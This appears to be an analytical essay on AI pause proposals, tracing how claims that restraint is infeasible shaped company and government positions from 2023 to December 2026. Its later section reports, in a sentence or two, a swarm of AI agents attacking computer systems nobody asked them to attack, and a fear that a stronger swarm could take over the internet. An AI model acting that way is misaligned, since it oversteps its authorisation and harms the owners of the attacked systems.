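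Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks many of the disputed actions, such as resigning publicly from an AI company, can help with both plans. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional unilateral pause, in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would then lose no more of its lead than the length of the trial. A trial would also test the claim that rivals will never stop. But if it failed because it was too short or because rivals didn't believe it, people could mistake the failure for proof of the claim.

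### Whether a pause would ever end

A newer argument is that a pause might be too hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (November 2026), who considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, argued that rapid AI progress depends on investment, which depends on market mood. If a pause frightened investors away, only the slow improvement of chips would be left to drive progress, and restarting would be hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since people now alive will otherwise die of ordinary causes. In the 2023 debate, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* had pointed to the bans on human cloning and embryo editing, which governments may never lift.

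In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds this worry baffling, comparing it to that of a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never being warm again. Grace says that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is really so great. The history of other technologies falls somewhere between these views. Korzekwa notes that American nuclear plants stopped getting cheaper around 1970, when regulation and protest reduced building, and half a century later they still struggle to compete. Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have lost decades because early hardware and funding favoured a different approach. Neural networks did eventually come back. A delay of decades is plausible, but a permanent one would require every later generation in every capable country to make the same choice.

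Delay also does less harm than the slogan suggests. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, a year's delay would only have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worth it if we count humanity's survival, or by up to 1 point if we count the lives of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay could easily do this, while researchers can still find simple improvements, but that decades of delay might not.

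It is hard to believe both that a pause could not hold and that it would never end, because an agreement too fragile to last three years would not last three hundred. wolajacy's argument avoids part of this contradiction, because a loss of investment can persist without inspectors. But if investors everywhere would abandon AI during a pause, a company that wanted to cheat would also find it harder to raise the money. The argument for fearing an endless pause therefore partly supports the claim that a pause is feasible.

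### Questions to ask about any such claim

A reader who meets a claim that some restriction is infeasible can learn a good deal from five questions.

1. Does the speaker mean "cannot" or "will not"? "Nobody could detect a hidden data centre" is a claim about feasibility, and "Congress will never pass it" is a forecast.
2. Does the obstacle depend on belief? Imagine that everyone involved woke up tomorrow convinced that the restriction would work. A bank run would stop, but a sealed laboratory would be just as hard to see into.
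3. Does the speaker gain if people believe it? This is a reason to check the claim, not to reject it. A claim deserves more trust when it comes from somebody who wanted the restriction to succeed.
4. Does the speaker name anything that would change their mind? Someone who has thought about the obstacle can usually say what would remove it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for example, explains what persuaded the head of Anthropic to favour slower progress.
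5. Did the obstacle shrink when somebody worked on it? The difficulty of telling earthquakes from bomb tests did, while the difficulty of cutting lead in smelters' air hardly did.

The claim that nobody could enforce Prohibition is a "cannot" claim, and the main obstacle, that millions of people wanted to drink, did not depend on anyone's belief about the law. The claim looks suspicious on the third and fourth questions. Some of its promoters stood to gain, including Pierre du Pont, the former head of the chemical company and a leader of the campaign for repeal, who hoped that taxes on alcohol would replace his income tax. Many campaigners also objected to the ban in principle, so better enforcement would not have changed their minds. But in January 1931 a commission appointed by President Hoover, most of whose members opposed repeal, also reported that enforcement was inadequate. Congress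 had sharply raised the penalties in 1929, and people kept drinking. This evidence, from the fifth question, outweighs the doubts about motive. The claim was right if it meant that the law could not come close to ending drinking, but wrong if it meant that the law could not reduce drinking.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a less clear case. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose American defence research and companies' secrets. The first reason is a "cannot" claim, and the obstacle is mostly physical, since a vaccine factory looks much the same whatever its owners intend. But the government also had secrets to protect, and it said it would not accept the text even with changes, which is a poor answer to the fourth question. The best evidence on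 whether the obstacle shrinks with work comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors gathered enough evidence to make Iraq admit in 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. Those inspectors had powers that only a defeated country would accept, so their success doesn't show that routine visits would have worked elsewhere. Routine inspections might have settled the question, but the negotiations ended without creating any.

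## What AI leaders and governments said about pausing, and what followed, 2023 to 2026

Heads of AI companies and government officials have responded to calls for a pause since 2023, and several have changed their positions. Comparing what they said with what they did next gives the most direct evidence on whether claims that restraint is infeasible held it back. By early December 2026, no group of leading developers or governments had agreed to a coordinated pause. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of whom had backed the pause proposed in 2023, were calling for slower development, and the US government had forced one company to withdraw its best models for nearly three weeks.

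### The replies to the 2023 letter

Few company leaders responded to the open letter of March 2023 by calling its proposed six-month pause impossible. Sam Altman said at an MIT event that April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, though its other work on GPT-4 raised safety issues. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told a New York Times podcast that he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that nobody could realistically stop every team from building larger models unless governments stepped in, and that it would be awful policy if they did.

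Pichai and Ng said that companies could not pause by themselves. The letter had allowed for this by calling on governments too, so neither reply showed that the proposal was infeasible. The firmest refusals were about China. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said a six-month pause would "simply benefit China". John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in May 2023 that if America stopped, its potential adversaries would not.

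Amodei did not sign the letter either. In September 2026 he said that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, he argued, so using them to study the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection is to the pause's value, and it would apply even if everyone had thought a pause workable.

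No major developer stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) says nobody heeded the letter, and some signers did not act on it themselves. Elon Musk signed it the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. Infeasibility claims probably mattered little at this stage, because most of the companies that would have had to pause did not want to.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

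In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's commitment did not depend on a treaty or an inspector, but a footnote allowed an exception, at first only for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

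In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He gave strategic, technical and political reasons, the three kinds that run through this debate. He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He also wrote that AI was worth trillions of dollars a year, so even simple rules were hard to enact. Amodei thought democracies could manage a "slight moderation" by denying China chips and using the resulting lead for more careful work. In the same essay he called the idea that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but he did not consider whether calling restraint untenable could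 be self-fulfilling too.

A month later, on 24 February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says it "cannot commit" to following its strictest recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had recently made a similar point, that no one company could slow down without help from regulators.

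Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post that day. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the protections Anthropic might need looked impossible for one company to achieve, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report had called "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

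Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay its work in two situations. If it had a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it would delay for as long as it thought the lead was significant. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong case that the risk was contained, it would delay until its own protections were at least as good.

The second commitment matches how a player behaves in an assurance game, holding back if the others do. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do. If two companies both follow the new policy, each will wait for evidence that the other has improved, and both will keep weak safeguards even if each would prefer that both were strong. Under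 the old policy, both would have kept strong safeguards, because neither would have weakened them first.

This is the clearest case in the record of an infeasibility claim leading someone to give up a form of restraint. Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others race on, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, before any of them had faced the choice. It is less certain that the world lost a pause as a result. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and that an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. They were more worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the world would lose the warning a real pause would have given.

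### An offer and an order in June 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, reads very differently from the January essay. It says that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Yet it says none of this is "necessarily impossible in principle", since governments have built verification systems for other complex technologies, such as for the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The main problem it identifies is that such systems took decades to build, and "We don't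 have that long".

Anthropic also wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if a way to verify a pause existed and other developers at or near the frontier did the same. It promised to help build the systems needed for verification. In terms of the game between two governments, the company was saying that it preferred joint restraint to racing alone, so its choice depended on p.

Many commentators responded with their own claims that restraint was infeasible. A Council on Foreign Relations article included a section called "Why the AI race can't slow down". In Scientific American, one sceptic said, "I'm not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down." Others doubted Anthropic's motives. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had confidentially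 filed to go public only days earlier, and Fortune (2026) mentioned the call for a pause alongside the company's valuation of almost $1 trillion.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI, at the government's request, also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model. An executive order that month had described early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare later called the result a licensing system in practice.

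The order did not pause development, but it is good evidence against the political claim that no American government would restrict a leading AI company while competing with China. An administration hostile to regulation did so within days, under existing law, and the company complied. The order is weaker evidence about a longer restriction, because nineteen days is too short for customers to leave permanently or for investors to panic, and a government acting against one company does not have to worry whether another government will do the same.

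In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Amodei asked for a formal version of this power. Frontier models would have to pass outside tests for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block or reverse the release of those that failed, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft. Anthropic had earlier supported limits on chip exports and laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei wrote that such measures were not enough, "but they have felt like all that was possible".

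This is close to the rule of anticipated reactions, by which people ask for what they expect to get. Amodei also asked for little because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic might therefore have made the same modest requests even if it had expected Congress to agree to whatever it asked for.

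### Slower, but not stopped

By September more company leaders were asking for a slowdown. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist dated 6 September, included a section on pacing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* that Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards, and wanted governments to prioritise coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, summarised the position as a promise that OpenAI would hold back on its own where necessary and an admission that this would not be enough.

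OpenAI's work was speeding up at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that on the day of the essay OpenAI reported that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's safety plan centres on building an automated AI researcher, which the company hopes will invent better safeguards. That may be sensible, but the same system could also speed up the research that Pachocki wants to pace.

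Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed within a week and gave two reasons for pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

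The essay proposed three steps. First, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for others. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They might need government help because parts of the agreement could be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The essay said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

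Musk posted that "Dario is right", and Altman also responded favourably. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward". Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which mostly quotes the Guardian, also reports an internal memo in which Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that companies must take the time to make AI safe. Altman said the public was "right to be afraid" of losing control of AI. The sceptic who had said in June that Musk would never slow down was wrong about what Musk would say, but nobody has shown that Musk's companies slowed down.

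The strongest opposition came from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that companies use to train AI. Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can". He thought companies should hold back products until they knew the products were safe, without new regulations. On 14 September President Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only help China. According to TechCrunch's headline, Huang told Trump that "we're not going to let an AI slowdown happen", which suggests that he thought a slowdown was possible and meant to prevent it.

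Pachocki returned to the subject in November with a proposal to coordinate a slowdown using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*). He wrote it partly in response to the news that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A few days earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that AI research at Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, mostly because of automation.

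On 30 November Amodei published a sequel that announced steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

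Six weeks is long compared with a rival's lead but short compared with the speed-up in research. A laboratory whose research runs k times faster than before would have to lose a share 1 − 1/k of its time to return to its earlier pace. METR's best estimate was k = 2, which would mean losing half of every year. Its range was k = 1.3 to k = 3, or 23 to 67 percent of the year. Six weeks is about 12 percent, and the rest of the company's research presumably continued during the delay. Anthropic has not said that it wants to return to the old pace, and the "slowdown" does not mean slower progress than in 2025.

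Outsiders also had limited means of checking whether a company was using its extra time as it had promised. An evaluator would need to know how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Amodei's example of an embedded evaluator is METR, but Kahn reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided its own.

### Infeasible, undesirable and worth trying

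Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also said that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". The same sentence gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. All three are reasons not to want a pause. The first would also be a reason to think a pause infeasible if China were certain to refuse to join, but the essay does not argue that it would refuse.

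Six days later, on 6 December, Amodei answered in more detail. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that if there were a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, "then yes, we should do it". He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last long, "but we should try".

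The two statements are consistent if the first was about a pause without China. Otherwise Amodei changed his mind on both points within a week, since a pause the world should try is neither undesirable nor, strictly, infeasible. Either way, the second statement is much more useful to a legislator, because in it he separates his forecast from the question of whether to try and describes the kind of pause he would support.

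Amodei expected a "global slowdown" instead. Democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies, and could do so without falling behind because limits on chip exports, better security and crackdowns on copying American models would slow China's progress. China would also slow itself somewhat because its Communist Party sees AI as a political threat. The two sides might also negotiate some restraint, such as a ban on the most horrific military uses. This plan relies partly on making China unable to race, so it needs less trust than a treaty would, but it could make China less willing to sign one.

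### What governments agreed

Trump's position shifted back and forth during the autumn. On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. In early November Trump told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

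The White House then set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Nvidia, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Nvidia had accepted some outside checking less than three months after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against a slowdown. None of these commitments limits how fast anyone trains models.

The United States and China also reached a small agreement in September. During a state visit, the White House announced a hotline on which the two governments could report AI incidents to each other, and both promised more cooperation. The hotline restrains neither country, but it can stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, weeks before they agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but they had already been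 negotiating over tests for nearly five years. The United States and China have no comparable negotiations on frontier AI to build on.

### Whether the claims held restraint back

| Date | Speaker | Position | Kind of claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Schmidt | A pause would benefit China | Strategic | No major developer paused |
| April 2023 | Altman | The letter lacked technical detail | Objection to the design | OpenAI went on building on GPT-4 |
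| January 2026 | Amodei | Stopping or substantially slowing is untenable | Technical, strategic and political | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause a month later |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | A verified pause is not impossible in principle | Conditional offer | No other developer took it up; the government briefly withdrew two models |
| September 2026 | Pachocki | Voluntary slowdowns should be commonplace | Call for restraint | OpenAI kept building an automated researcher |
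| September 2026 | Huang | Companies should not slow down | Opposition | Nvidia accepted auditors |
| September 2026 | Trump | A slowdown would only help China | Strategic | A voluntary accord and a hotline with China |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Pausing is infeasible and undesirable | Strategic, and an objection to the goal | He qualified both words six days later |
| 6 December 2026 | Amodei | A global pause is very unlikely but worth trying | Forecast | Too early to say |

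The change in 2026 did not begin with anyone refuting the claims that restraint was infeasible, which suggests that those claims were not the main obstacle to it. In January Amodei saw no way to enforce an agreement, and in June Anthropic still thought that training runs were easy to hide. No inspection system had come into use in between.

AI was now improving faster and doing more of the work of developing AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent. Anthropic said that its AI was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own systems, and that the length of task AI could reliably complete was doubling every four months instead of every seven. Amodei changed course in September because of this acceleration and the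 attack by OpenAI's agents. He became more willing to attempt a slowdown before one had become any more likely to succeed. The January claim therefore seems to have depended partly on how much he wanted a slowdown, which is the doubt Biggs raised about beliefs that serve as excuses.

In several cases, the political climate also changed first. Anthropic gave an anti-regulatory climate as a reason for dropping its promise in February. By June, Amodei found policymakers "unusually open" to action, which he credited to visible dangers, early economic effects and a public backlash. A company that follows politics in this way will call restraint realistic only when it is popular, so its statements tell listeners little that they could not learn from the news.

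The investor Michael Burry offered a more cynical explanation. He called the September appeals "self-serving" and argued that warnings of danger work as hype before a company goes public. The timing gives this some support, since Anthropic's June post came days after its confidential filing. But the warnings continued after Anthropic's stock market debut in November. A six-week delay would also be unlikely to impress new shareholders, although Anthropic might see it as a way to advertise its careful work.

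A different commercial motive fits the record better. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and had boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help keep the leader in front, whereas a full stop would cut off the growth that shareholders were paying for. A leading company that cared only about money would say "Slow down, but do not pause," but so would somebody who sincerely held the views in Amodei's essays. Only an action that hurt the company and helped a competitor would distinguish the two.

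Two pieces of evidence still point the other way. Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected rivals not to match it, and it limited what it asked of governments partly because more did not seem possible. Both decisions had drawbacks even if no pause would have followed otherwise. If Anthropic had still had a public promise to stop, it would have faced hard questions when METR reported in November that the company's research had doubled in speed. And if Anthropic had in 2024 drafted its plan for blocking dangerous releases, Congress might have had a finished proposal to consider when the mood changed in 2026.

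The record covers public statements and leaves out most of the places where a claim of infeasibility could have an effect. It contains no account of an official who removed a pause from a briefing because Amodei had called the idea untenable, or of how Beijing read that remark. It also includes no comparable industry whose leaders stayed silent. The people who spoke had the most power to make a pause happen, so when they said it would not happen, they may only have been announcing their own decision.

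Anthropic has said that it expects it would pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's company each published the same statement or refused to, people who claim that rivals would never stop would no longer have to guess what the American ones want. The favourable replies to Amodei's September essay did not include such a statement, because all of them endorsed a plan that rules out halting.
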